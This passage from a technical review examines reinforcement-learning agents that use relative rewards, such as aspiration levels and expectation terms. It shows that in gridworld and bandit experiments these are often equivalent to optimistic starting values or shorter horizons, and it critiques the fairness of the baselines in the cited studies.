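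This makes sense in a grid without hazards. Until an agent finds the food, every objective reward is 0, so doubling the aspiration level doubles all the Q-values without changing their order. Any positive level therefore produces the same search for the first meal. The size of the level begins to matter when the agent has to weigh a reward it has found against places it hasn't tried, which it has to do repeatedly in the lifetime task. Poison complicates the first search a little, because the agent compares a known loss with the penalty for an empty square.

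In the large grid, the two best agents combined Expect with Compare and did better than the agent with Compare alone. The translation suggests that their effective settings explain the advantage. One agent has weights of 0.6 on Expect and 0.1 on Compare, and the other has 0.9 on Objective, 0.9 on Expect and 0.3 on Compare. Despite these different weights, both have an effective aspiration level of exactly 1/700, a short horizon and a learning rate above 1. An ordinary Q-learner with the same settings would make the same choices and earn the same score.

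The discount factor is more likely than the learning rate to have caused the improvement. The Compare agent did best with a learning rate of 0.5, though it could have gone up to 0.9, so that upper limit does not seem to have held it back. Its discount factor, however, was stuck at 0.99. Dubey and colleagues say they did not investigate in detail how discounting interacts with their two terms.

### Comparison and optimistic starting values

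In Dubey and colleagues' gridworlds, comparison with a fixed aspiration level can be reduced algebraically to optimistic starting values, contrary to their conclusion. Given the same random draws, a Compare agent and its optimistic equivalent should visit the same squares in the same order, except where rounding errors make them differ.

Their main text gives the conclusion of their test but not the starting values they tried, and those values could explain the disagreement. Even a starting value of 1, which is as much as food is worth, corresponds to an aspiration level of only 0.01. The best level in the small lifetime task was 0.05, which corresponds to a starting value of 5, and the best level in the one-time task corresponds to 90. A test of only small starting values could have missed the useful ones. The optimistic agent may also have had a different learning rate or exploration rate,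 or the two agents may have differed by chance.

Their conclusion would be correct if the aspiration level changed during the agent's life, or if the agent combined Compare and Expect. An ordinary learner needs a different discount factor to match the Expect term, no matter how high its initial estimates are.

Despite the equivalence, aspiration levels can still be useful for convenience. A designer may find it easier to guess that a good policy earns about 0.9 per step than to work out a starting value of 90, which also has to change whenever the discount factor does. With an aspiration level, the program does that conversion automatically. Experiments that compare an aspiration level with a starting value of 0 don't test this convenience.

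### A reversed preference

With two rewards to choose between, the shorter horizon that comes with the Expect term can make an agent choose the wrong one.

Imagine a fork with two corridors, each of which takes five steps and leads back to the fork. The left corridor gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The right corridor gives nothing for four steps and 10 on the fifth. Over a life of 2,500 steps, an agent that always goes right earns 5,000, and one that always goes left earns 500.

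With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 10 is worth 9.61 at the fork, and an ordinary learner that has explored both corridors goes right. An Expect term with a weight of 0.9 reduces the discount factor to 0.52, which makes the reward of 10 worth 0.74 at the fork. This is less than the 1 on the left, so the agent goes left every time. Both corridors take equally long, so later trips don't change the comparison.

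The Q-values of an agent with only the Expect term show how this happens. Once the agent knows the right corridor well, its Q-value is about 5.0 for the fifth step and 2.6 for the fourth. The fourth step gives no objective reward, so the Expect term contributes 0.9 × (0 − 2.6) = −2.3. At the third step, it contributes about −1.2 in the same way. Because the term leaves out the value of the next state, it doesn't account for the agent's progress towards the reward and penalises the agent at each step for expecting future reward.

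The preference reverses at an Expect weight of about 0.76. The best Expect agents in the one-time tasks had weights of 0.8 (Dubey and colleagues) and 0.9 (Petrowski and Gašić), so both would go left at this fork. Adding an Objective term would not help, for the reason given earlier. A fixed aspiration level would encourage the agent to try both corridors, but it would still settle on the left one.

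More experience won't correct the mistake at the fork, because the agent's estimates can be perfectly accurate for its subjective reward and still lead it to give up nine tenths of the objective reward. The Compare agent that avoided the food, by contrast, had inaccurate estimates, and it returned to the food as they improved.

### What a fair comparison requires

To test whether expectations and aspirations help, an experimenter has to let the ordinary learner use the same discount factors, learning rates and starting values. In the search by Dubey and colleagues, Expect weights from 0.1 to 1 gave the learner effective discount factors from 0.90 down to 0.495 and effective learning rates up to 1.8. The ordinary learner had a discount factor of 0.99, a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of at most 0.9. A fair baseline would cover all these discount factors and learning rates, including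 learning rates above 1, which experimenters rarely try. Its starting values would range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which matches aspiration levels from 0 to 1 when the best reward per step is 1.

With enough search, a baseline tuned this thoroughly will do at least as well as an agent with a fixed aspiration level in a task that meets the conditions above. The experiment could still show which kind of agent is easier to tune, or which does better in tasks where the equivalence fails, such as those that need a neural network. To support claims about exploration, the experiment should also include an agent designed to explore, as the lever experiments did.

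Each kind of learner should also get the same amount of search, and counting reward functions is a poor way to measure it. Dubey and colleagues tried ten weights for the Objective term alone, but all ten describe the same learner. Their 120 combinations of weights without a Compare term amount to just 11 different learners at any given learning rate and exploration rate. Testing the same learner again can produce a lucky score but can't find a better setting. By contrast, the Compare term alone gave about 20 learners with different starting values. Testing 20 aspiration levels in 100 environments for 2,500 steps each takes 5 million steps of experience, before any tuning of the learning rate. An ordinary learner should get as many steps to find its own best settings.

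Even after an equal search, luck can still affect the comparison between agents. If the runs are independent and the standard deviations are as large as those in the one-time task, an experimenter would need roughly 430 environments per agent for the Expect agent's small lead over the Objective agent to reach three standard errors. Giving all agents the same environments and random draws can reduce that number.

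The winners should then be tested in environments that were not used to select them. Moving the food and hazards would remove the advantage of a lucky choice. Changing the food's value would be a harder test, because it would show how much an agent depends on an aspiration level tuned in advance. The test environments should also include forks like the one above, which can reveal a short horizon.

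Experimenters can check their programs by running each relative-reward agent and its ordinary translation with the same random draws. If the agent with a fixed aspiration level and the one with the matching starting value take different paths, one of the programs has an error or the task breaks one of the conditions. Dubey and colleagues have made their code public, so other researchers could run this check on the original gridworlds. It would also help to clarify the details of the parameter search, because several winning agents explored at a rate of 0.01 although the stated range begins at 0.1.

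Agents have to be scored by objective reward, because subjective rewards are not comparable between agents. The score has to cover the agent's whole life so that it includes the reward lost while exploring. After a long stay on the food, the three agents with final Q-values of 100, 5 and 1.04 receive subjective rewards of 1, 0.05 and about 0.01 per step, although all three are eating the same food.

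## Aspiration levels that move with experience

An aspiration level that moves with experience can lead an agent to retry options it gave up on long ago. A fixed level only changes the agent's initial estimates, so its influence fades as the agent gains experience.

Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 8 chooses between two levers, and its estimate for each lever is the latest reward minus the level at the time. Lever A pays 6, so its estimate is −2. Lever B paid 4 the only time the agent tried it, so its estimate is −4. B now pays 10, but the agent never finds out because it keeps pulling A, which has the higher estimate. A higher fixed level wouldn't help, since it would lower both estimates equally. But if the designer raises the level from 8 to 11 while the agent is pulling A, the next pull lowers A's estimate to 6 − 11 = −5, while B's is still −4. The agent then tries B, gets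 10 − 11 = −1, and stays with it.

Lowering the level, by contrast, makes the agent even less likely to try B. If the level drops from 8 to 5, A's estimate rises to 1 at the next pull while B's stays at −4.

The same thing happens when the level rises gradually. Suppose it goes up by $c$ at every step, and let $P$ be an arm's estimate with the current level added back. For the arm that the agent pulls,

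$$P \leftarrow P + \alpha(r - P) + c$$

and for every other arm, $P \leftarrow P + c$. Every estimate goes up by $c$, but experience corrects only the estimate for the arm the agent pulls. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c = 0.005$, that estimate settles about 0.05 above the arm's average reward, while an arm that the agent ignores gains 0.5 every 100 steps. A rising level therefore works like a bonus for arms the agent hasn't tried lately.

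### Ten arms with stable rewards

Dubey and colleagues tested moving aspiration levels on a choice between ten arms. The best arm has an average reward of 1, and the averages of the other nine are random numbers between −1 and 0.9. Each reward has added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent pulls 5,000 times, and the scores are averages over 2,000 rounds. In three other versions of the task, the arms are nearly identical, swap their rewards halfway through, or change a little at every step.

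| Task | Objective reward only | Fixed level | Moving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct arms | 4,384 (220) | 4,649 (183) | 4,796 (326) |
| Nearly identical arms | 4,792 (135) | 4,786 (133) | 4,791 (133) |
| Reshuffle halfway | 4,191 (180) | 4,561 (235) | 4,559 (240) |
| Constant drift | 32,220 (9,930) | 30,880 (9,933) | 34,609 (10,718) |

(Standard deviations are in brackets.)

With distinct arms, the agent with a moving aspiration level scored highest of the three learners, followed by the one with a fixed level and then the ordinary learner. The standard error of each average is less than 8, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard exploration rule, beat all three with a score of 4,876. Always pulling the best arm would earn 5,000 on average.

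UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of pulls so far and $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm $a$. After 100 pulls, an arm that the agent has tried once gets a bonus of 3.0, and one that it has tried 80 times gets 0.34. UCB thus favours arms about which the agent knows little, and it doesn't need anyone to choose an aspiration level.

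The best moving level started at 2, rose to 2.5 after 50 steps, 2.75 after 100, 3 after 150 and 3.5 after 200, and then stayed there. In this task, an arm's estimate is the average of its subjective rewards, which equals its average objective reward minus the average level at the times when the agent pulled it. For an arm tried only in the first 50 steps, the amount subtracted is 2. For an arm pulled almost constantly, it is about 2.56 by step 200 and 3.31 by step 1,000. By then the neglected arm has an advantage of 1.31, which is enough to make the agent retry a good arm whose first few rewards were unlucky. Once the agent returns to that arm, the current level of 3.5 is subtracted from its new rewards too, and the advantage soon shrinks.

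A fixed level can't do this. Under the printed update rule, it lowers all the averages equally, so it should have no effect once the agent has tried every arm. An agent that then always took the arm with the highest average would sometimes settle on one with an average of, say, 0.7 and lose 1,500 over its life. The fixed-level agent's standard deviation of 183 is too small for this to have happened often, so the program may have given the starting estimates more weight than the printed rule does.

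The ordinary learner had a different handicap, which was that it took a random action 10% of the time throughout its life. This reduced its reward by about 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.0945 per pull, or 472 in total. That is more than its deficit against either of the other agents, neither of which took random actions. With an exploration rate of 1%, the loss would be only 47, although the learner would take longer to find the best arm. All the winning agents in the bandit experiments had exploration rates of 0 or 0.1. An ordinary learner that explored a lot at first and then stopped would be harder to beat.

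### Nearly identical arms

In the second task, the best arm still pays 1 on average, but the others all pay between 0.87 and 0.97. Neither kind of aspiration level helped, and the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

This is mainly because the noise hides the differences between the arms. The average gap between the best arm and another is 0.08. The agent would have to pull each of the two arms about 310 times before the standard error of the measured difference was as small as the difference itself. Doing that for all ten arms would take more than 3,000 of its 5,000 pulls. Exploring can also add little reward, since picking at random already earns about 4,640.

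Dubey and colleagues compare this with the "paradox of choice", the idea that having many similar options leaves people less satisfied without helping them choose better. UCB did pick the best arm more often than the other agents, so it was possible to do better on the task.

### Arms that change

In the reshuffle task, the arms randomly swap their rewards after 2,500 pulls. The agents use a constant learning rate instead of a plain average, so that recent rewards count for more. A fixed aspiration level of 3.5 did as well as the best moving level, and both beat the ordinary learner by about 370 points. The ordinary learner again lost about 470 points through its random pulls.

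After the reshuffle, both agents with aspiration levels also did better than UCB, probably because of their learning rate. UCB gives equal weight to every reward from an arm. If an arm's reward averaged 1 over 2,400 pulls and then drops to 0, UCB's average for that arm is still 0.8 after another 600 pulls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall about halfway to 0 in seven pulls. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the standard version of UCB is not designed for changing rewards.

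Among these tasks, a fixed level did worse than objective reward alone only under constant drift. The average rewards of the ten arms start near 0, and each then moves up or down at random by about 0.1 per step. Some arms eventually give far more reward than any did at the start. An agent that always knew the best arm would earn a total reward of roughly 37,300. The moving-level agent earned 93% of that, the ordinary learner 86% and the fixed-level agent 83%.

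The best moving level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, reaching 26.5 at the end of the agent's life. By then even the best arm typically gives a reward of only about 11, so every reward falls far short of the level. The agent's choices are still better, because the rising level makes it keep returning to arms that may have improved, without any need for random actions. The ordinary learner relies on random actions and tries each neglected arm only about once every 100 steps, by which time the arm's average reward has typically moved by about 1. This probably explains why the ordinary learner did best with a learning rate of 0.8, which mostly discards old rewards.

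Dubey and colleagues conclude that a fixed level is harmful under constant drift, but the harm may come from the learning rate of 0.1 that they report for the fixed-level agent. A fixed level is equivalent to a starting value, and with a learning rate of 0.8 the influence of a starting value falls below 1% after three pulls. A fixed-level agent with the same learning and exploration rates as the ordinary learner should therefore have earned almost the same amount. Dubey and colleagues say they tuned these rates for every kind of reward, so it is puzzling that their search didn't find such an agent.

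### Schedules set by a designer

None of these agents worked out its own aspiration level. For the stationary task, Dubey and colleagues divided the agent's lifetime into blocks of 50 steps and searched for the best level in the first block, then the second, and so on. For the drifting task, they tried increases of up to 0.2 per step. The best increase, 0.005, was the smallest they tried, so an even slower rise might have worked better.

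A schedule that suits one task can be wrong for another. In the large gridworld, Dubey and colleagues had to lower the Compare agent's aspiration level halfway through its life, because the agent needed a high level only until it found the food. In the version without hazards, lowering the level by 10% raised the agent's score from 132 to 145, although the 145 may be a misprint.

Cutting the aspiration level should reduce the agent's aversion to the food. A cut raises subjective rewards, so the estimates along the agent's usual route recover while those for neglected squares stay the same. Detours through neglected squares then look worse by comparison. The size of the improvement is surprising, however, because the level in this grid was only 0.001. A 10% cut changes the subjective reward by 0.0001 per step, which is like subtracting 0.01 from every estimate of an ordinary learner when each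 visit to the food is worth 1.

The designer therefore has to know in advance whether the agent will need to explore more or less over time. Dubey and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their own aspiration levels, perhaps with one part of the agent tracking changes in the environment and adjusting the level for the part that learns from reward.

### Levels learned from the agent's own rewards

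The obvious way for an agent to set its own level is to use a running average of its rewards, as in reward centering. But if the average adapts too quickly, the agent can stay with an option that has become worse than another. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 10 and the agent's level is 10, so A's estimate is 0. Lever B gives 8, and its estimate from an earlier try is 8 − 10 = −2. Now A's reward slowly declines to 6. If the level falls just as fast, A's estimate stays near 0, and the agent never switches to B even though B now gives 2 more. If the level is still close to 10 when A's reward drops below 8, A's estimate falls below −2 and the agent switches.

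Economists studied learned aspiration levels well before these simulations. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) analysed a decision maker who keeps no estimates. The decision maker becomes more likely to repeat the latest action after a reward above the aspiration level, and less likely after a reward below it. The aspiration level moves towards the rewards received.

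A simple rule of this kind works as follows. Let every reward $r$ be between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the probability of the action that the agent has just taken. The agent then updates

$$q \leftarrow \begin{cases} q + \lambda(r-\rho)(1-q) & \text{if } r \ge \rho \\ q - \lambda(\rho - r)\,q & \text{if } r < \rho \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \rho \leftarrow \rho + \beta(r-\rho)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are small positive numbers. If $\beta = 0$, the level is fixed.

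Börgers and Sarin show that a moving aspiration level can improve long-run performance by preventing the agent from being dissatisfied with even the best available action. Suppose arm A always pays 0.6, arm B always pays 0.4 and the level is fixed at 0.8. Every pull disappoints the agent and makes it less likely to choose the same arm again. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, the shifts away from A and B balance on average when $0.2p^2 = 0.4(1-p)^2$, which gives $p \approx 0.59$, so the agent never settles on the better arm. If the level can move, it falls until it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Only A then satisfies the agent, which ends up pulling A every time.

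Börgers and Sarin also show that a moving level can cause lasting mistakes when rewards are random. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and both otherwise give 0. Under the rule above, the probability of choosing A settles around 0.68 and the level around 0.57. The agent therefore earns 0.57 per pull, when it could earn 0.7 by always choosing A. Psychologists call this probability matching, because the agent chooses each option about as often as that option gives a reward. In the working-paper version, they write that these deviations persist "in a large class of decision problems".

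More experience doesn't solve the problem. Even an agent that almost always pulls A gets nothing on 30% of its pulls, and each failure makes it more likely to pull B. Its successes can't make up for this, because a probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise. If the level were fixed at 0 instead, failures would have no effect, and with small enough steps the agent would nearly always end up pulling only A. So a moving level can be worse than a low fixed level, although it is better than a fixed level that is too high.

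The level in this rule changes the outcome, even though it is the same for both arms, because the rule treats gains and losses differently. The chosen arm's probability $q$ changes in proportion to $1-q$ after a gain and to $q$ after a loss. If both changes were proportional to $1-q$, the level would cancel out, as a baseline does in the policy gradient method, and the expected change in the probability of A would be $\lambda p(1-p)(0.7-0.3)$.

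### Two learners in a repeated game

An aspiration level can have a different effect when rewards also depend on another learner's choices. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

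In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied players who repeat their last action if its payoff at least matched their aspiration level. If the payoff fell short, they switch with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Each player's aspiration level gradually follows their payoffs and occasionally jumps at random. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if the levels move slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

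For example, using the numbers above, suppose both players cooperate and have aspiration levels of 3. Neither has a reason to switch. If a random jump then raises the first player's level to 3.5, that player is no longer satisfied with 3, defects and gets 4. The second player gets 0 and soon defects too, so both get 1. This is far below what either aspires to, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time and are satisfied again. This works only if their levels are still close to 3 by then. If the levels fell quickly, the players would get used to 1 and go on defecting.

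Mutual defection is less stable because both players can become dissatisfied at the same time. Suppose both have aspiration levels of 1 and a jump raises the first player's level. That player tries cooperating and gets 0, while the second player gets 4, which raises the second player's level a little. When the first player goes back to defecting, each gets 1, which is now below both of their levels. If they both switch in the same round, they find that mutual cooperation gives each of them 3.

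Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, had found a similar result for aspiration levels that stay fixed during the game but must equal the players' long-run average payoffs. Their players adjust the probabilities of their actions, much like the decision maker with two arms. They don't need to know the game's payoffs or observe what the other player did. But the result depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. If players met a new partner from a large population each time, a defector would keep the extra payoff because the victim could not respond.

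Aspiration levels that move don't always lead to cooperation. In a later model from Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), players keep their levels fixed for a round of many games and adjust them between rounds. Play can settle on an outcome that no alternative would improve for both players, or on certain equilibria of the single game, which may be worse for both. Mutual defection appears to be one of these equilibria, since neither player is hurt if the other starts to cooperate. The players' initial aspirations influence which outcome they reach, so two players who start with low expectations may never learn to cooperate.

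Slow adaptation can also help one player at another's expense. Napel (2002) studied a simple version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players whose aspirations moved with experience eventually stopped losing the money to refusals, but the model did not favour any particular split. In simulations, players did better if they were slow to lower their aspirations and slow to change their behaviour when badly disappointed. Bendor and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people's aspirations change more slowly than their choices.

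An aspiration level can also come from other people's results. Denrell and colleagues (2025) re-examine how aspirations should respond to turbulence in a firm when managers judge themselves against their peers, and ask which shared level would give the firm the best long-run performance. Peer comparison can fail when a downturn cuts every manager's results by the same amount. Nobody falls behind the average, so nobody has a new reason to look for something better, whereas a manager with an absolute target would notice the loss.

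## Robustness when the environment changes

When a reliable source of reward disappears, a learner has to stop valuing it before it will look elsewhere. In simulated worlds where the food moves, agents with relative reward did this far better than an ordinary Q-learner. Most of the gain came from the aspiration level. The ordinary learner's settings also made it very slow to forget.

### Food that moves

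Dubey and colleagues changed their small grid so that the food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps. The agent lives for 5,000 steps and can stay on the food whenever it finds it. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Terms in the subjective reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Objective | 840 (578) |
| Expect | 1,483 (767) |
| Compare | 2,669 (540) |
| Expect and Compare | 2,846 (588) |

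The Objective agent earned less over its lifetime than the food offered in its first location alone, and it generally failed to find the food again after a move. The Expect term made little difference when the food stayed in one place but helped a good deal when it moved. Assuming 100 independent environments again, the Expect agent's lead over the Objective agent is almost seven standard errors. Adding Expect to Compare gained only 177, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is weaker evidence.

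### One missed meal

Suppose an Objective agent has stayed on the food long enough for its estimate to reach 100. With a learning rate of 0.9, the first visit without food gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the estimate falls to 99.1. The agent still expects to eat at every later step, so it has lost one meal out of the equivalent of a hundred. It takes 77 such visits to halve the estimate. The surrounding squares have estimates nearly as high, because they used to lead to the food, so the agent wanders among them and keeps coming back. (The best Objective agent had a learning rate that grew with the size of the error, so its exact numbers would differ.)

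An agent with only an Expect term, at a weight of 0.9, values staying on the food at just 0.99. When the food disappears, the agent's subjective reward is 0.9 × (0 − 0.99) = −0.89, and a single visit cuts the estimate to 0.18. Stepping off the square now has a higher estimate, 0.52, so the agent moves to a neighbouring square. From there, the estimate for going back is still 0.99, so the agent returns. It finds nothing, and that estimate drops to −0.24, below the estimate for an action it has never tried.

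An ordinary learner with a discount factor of 0.52 and a learning rate of 1.71 would react the same way, by the earlier algebra. The next table separates the effects of these two settings.

| Discount factor | Learning rate | Share of the estimate left after one unrewarded stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.71 | 98.3% |
| 0.52 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.52 | 1.71 | 18% |

The short horizon matters most, because an agent that looks only a couple of meals ahead loses much of the reward it expected when one fails to arrive. A learning rate above 1 also helps by making the agent overcorrect, which can push its estimate for the old site below 0 and give it a reason to stay away. In a grid without hazards, an ordinary learner whose estimates start at 0 can never have one fall below 0 with a learning rate of 1 or less, however short its horizon.

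Dubey and colleagues report that the Expect agent did worse when its weight was too low or too high. The best weight was 0.9 and the largest they tried was 1, so "too high" refers to only one setting, and its horizon was almost the same as the best one's. That setting's lower score could easily be noise or the result of even stronger overcorrection.

Once the Expect agent has given up on the old site, it still has to find the new one largely by chance, which is probably why it scored so far below the Compare agent.

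### What the aspiration level adds

To explain the Compare agent's success, Dubey and colleagues returned to the row of four squares and moved the food from the fourth square to the first after 50 steps. The Objective agent had not found the food in its new position by step 100, while the Compare agent and the agent with both Expect and Compare found it quickly.

An untried action has an estimate of 0, so an agent has a strong reason to explore once its estimate for the old food falls below 0. The table shows how many unrewarded stays that takes with a learning rate of 0.1, an aspiration level of 0.95 and weights of 1.

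| Agent | Estimate after 45 meals | Unrewarded stays needed | Estimate after 1,200 meals | Unrewarded stays needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 4.4 | never gets there | 70 | never gets there |
| Compare | 0.22 | 3 | 3.5 | 37 |
| Expect and Compare | 1.03 | 7 | 1.04 | 7 |

Dubey and colleagues write that the agent with both terms adapts fastest because it receives the most negative subjective reward when the food disappears. It does lose more per visit than the Compare agent, but after a short stay its estimate also has to fall further. With these settings, it adapts faster only after a long stay, because the Compare agent's estimate keeps growing as long as the agent keeps eating, whereas the Expect term stops the other agent's estimate at 1.04.

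A well-chosen aspiration level can have the same effect without an Expect term. If the food is worth 1 and the level is also 1, the subjective reward on the food is 0, so the estimate doesn't grow, and one missed meal makes it negative. In the grid used by Dubey and colleagues, one action in ten goes astray, so an agent that always tries to stay on the food earns about 0.9 per step. The best aspiration level in this experiment was also 0.9, which would explain why the Expect term added so little to Compare.

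This result depends on the kind of change the agent faces. The food moved, but it was always worth 1, so a level that suited the first location suited all the others. If the second location had offered food worth 0.5, an agent with a level of 0.9 would have received −0.4 for every meal there. It would have kept leaving to try other squares until its estimates for them had fallen even lower. In the bandit experiments, the fixed level did worse under constant drift than objective reward alone.

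### A follow-up with inferred pain

Petrowski and Gašić ran the same kind of task in their grid without poison or sinkholes, again with 5,000 steps and a move every 1,250 steps. Over 300 environments, the best Objective agent scored 1,587, the best Expect agent 2,371 and the best Compare agent 4,171. The agent with both Expect and Compare scored 4,194.

The agents rank in the same order as in the original experiment, but the gap between the last two has nearly disappeared. It is about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Both of these agents did best with an aspiration level of 1, the full value of the food. At that level, a missed meal was enough to make the Compare agent's estimate negative, which left little for the Expect term to correct.

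The Compare agent spent 83% of its lifetime on the food. It missed about 830 meals, compared with about 230 in the shorter task where the food never moved. Each of the three later searches therefore took roughly 200 steps.

Petrowski and Gašić tested their "pain" penalty here too. The penalty is the agent's estimated probability of being in pain, multiplied by a weight. The estimate comes from a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen condition from a series of observations.

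In the "normal" version, one step with a negative reward before the penalty raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.67, and a few more bring it to 0.75. In the "chronic" version, such steps are as likely when the agent is in pain as when it isn't, so the estimate stays at 0.78.

| Terms | No penalty | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expect | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
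| Compare | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Objective and Compare | 4,009 | 4,166 | 4,205 |
| Expect and Compare | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |

The penalty more than doubled the Objective agent's score but hardly changed the Compare agent's. This is expected if the penalty mainly substitutes for an aspiration level, as it did when the food stayed put. The best Objective agent with chronic pain had a weight of 0.7 on reward and 0.9 on pain, so it received $0.7r - 0.9 \times 0.78$, or about $0.7(r - 1)$. This makes it equivalent to a Compare agent with an aspiration level of 1, and it scored almost the same as the best Compare agent. In six of the seven categories, the winning weights with chronic pain give an effective aspiration level between 0.97 and 1.

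The fourth row of the table fits the same pattern. This agent's Objective weight had to be at least 0.1 and its Compare weight at most 1, so without the penalty its effective level could not exceed 0.91. It scored about 160 less than the pure Compare agent. Adding chronic pain raised its effective level to 1.00, and it then scored higher than the pure Compare agent.

Petrowski and Gašić find it notable that chronic pain beat normal pain, although they consider chronic pain the maladaptive version. The range of weights they searched can explain this result for the agent with only the Objective term. For this agent, the normal penalty is also constant, and even the largest pain weight and the smallest reward weight give an effective level of only 0.54. The winning agent had exactly those weights, so a wider search might well have found a better one.

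The normal penalty does react to change if the agent also has an Expect term. A missed meal then makes the subjective reward negative and the penalty jumps, which could in principle help the agent notice that the food has moved. It raised the Expect agent's score from 2,371 to 3,896. But the constant chronic penalty raised it further, to 4,198, so the experiment provides no evidence that the agent benefited from sensing the change as opposed to having a higher aspiration level. (The chronic agents also had much lower well-being, by the measure that Petrowski and Gašić use.)

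### Expectations that parents pass on

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) uses expectations to change the reward function itself over many generations. His simulated creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds in a small world with plants to eat. They can starve, reproduce and collect useless coins. They all share one neural network, which learns continuously from their experience.

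An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of components. At the start, the weights are 0.3 for food, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin, with a fixed penalty for pain and early death. Each Ent inherits these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward it should have accumulated from each component by a given age.

When a mother gives birth, she compares her total for each component with the expectation for her age. If she has accumulated 4 from coins and the expectation was 6, both the expectation and the weight on coins go down by a small fixed step, and her child inherits the lower values. If she had accumulated 8, both would have gone up. Bailey calls this RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

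RULE works almost in the opposite way to hedonic adaptation. When an Ent collects more coins than expected, its children expect more coins and also find each coin more rewarding. RULE subtracts nothing from the reward an individual Ent learns from.

Bailey tested the rule by steadily increasing the supply of coins. Populations with fixed behaviour could survive at 30 coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent their time on coins instead of eating and reproducing. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins every ten seconds. After 10,000 seconds it had reached 107 in the slow version and 150 in the fast one, and it kept rising until the experiment ended at 20,000 seconds. The table shows how many populations survived.

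| Condition | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolving bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, RULE and evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone kept populations alive about 60% longer than fixed behaviour, but they all died out. Bailey notes that Ents could have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, even with the original weights, because they would have lived longer and had more offspring. The populations died out before the Ents discovered this. With RULE, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, and the Ents picked up only nearby coins.

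The rule could also raise a weight. When coins acted as vitamins that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight on coins climbed to its maximum of 1 and every population survived. This happened even when the Ents had never seen a coin before and the weight started at 0.001. When useless coins were introduced in the same way, the weight stayed near 0.

Poisonous coins were harder to survive. Nine of 12 populations survived when the poison was weak and the supply rose slowly, but none of 12 survived when the poison was strong and the supply rose quickly. Bailey attributes the difference to the speed of the rise, but the strength of the poison changed too, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

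The controls are good evidence that rewards should be able to change. They are much less informative about expectations, because no condition changes the rewards without using an expectation. An obvious control would be a population in which each child inherits its mother's reward weights with small random changes. Ents with a lower weight on coins have more children when coins are plentiful, so natural selection alone might reduce that weight. The condition with evolving bodies does not test this, because traits such as size and lifespan evolve but the reward weights do not. If the control population did as well as the one with RULE, the comparison with expectation would be unnecessary.

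### Comparison without learning

Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, also use selection to determine which agents prosper, but their agents don't learn. Each of 400 agents searches for food on a map. Its mood depends partly on the food it has found and partly on how its mood compares with the average of eight "friends". A fixed trait between 0 and 1 determines how much this comparison counts. The half of the population that gathers the most food, after a deduction for searching, leaves offspring with the same traits.

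Social comparison was useful when food was scarce. After about 40 generations on the scarce map, agents that gave it a weight of 0.8 were the most common. On the map with plenty of food, agents with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 did better. The pattern was the same when agents with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 competed directly.

The figures, their captions, the text of the experiment and the list of findings all show that comparison with neighbours helped when food was scarce. The abstract instead states, probably by mistake, that comparison is more harmful to survival under scarcity, and the closing discussion repeats this.

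Even the correct version is weak evidence about adapting to change. Each run used one type of map throughout, so no agent faced a switch from abundant to scarce food. The maps also differed in layout as well as the amount of food, with scarce food scattered at random and abundant food growing in patches. Comparison with friends also affected exploration differently from an aspiration level. An agent in this model searches farther away when its motivation rises above its usual level, so doing better than its friends can lead it to explore, whereas the Compare agent in the gridworld explores because its reward falls short of its aspiration level.

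### Quick adaptation without relative reward

Neither of the two gridworld studies tested an ordinary learner with a shorter horizon or high starting estimates in the changing environment, so their results can't show that relative reward is better than adjusting those settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (Chalmers and Luczak, 2022) made a fairer comparison with an ordinary learner, but it tested a different idea.

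The agent computes the usual reward prediction error and multiplies it by the probability with which it chose the action. If it picks its favourite arm 90% of the time and gets less reward than expected, it applies 90% of the normal correction. If it tries an arm that it picks 2% of the time and gets more reward than expected, it applies only 2%. It therefore gives up a failing favourite quickly but needs a lot of evidence before it adopts a new one. The rule changes the learning rate from one choice to the next, but not the reward.

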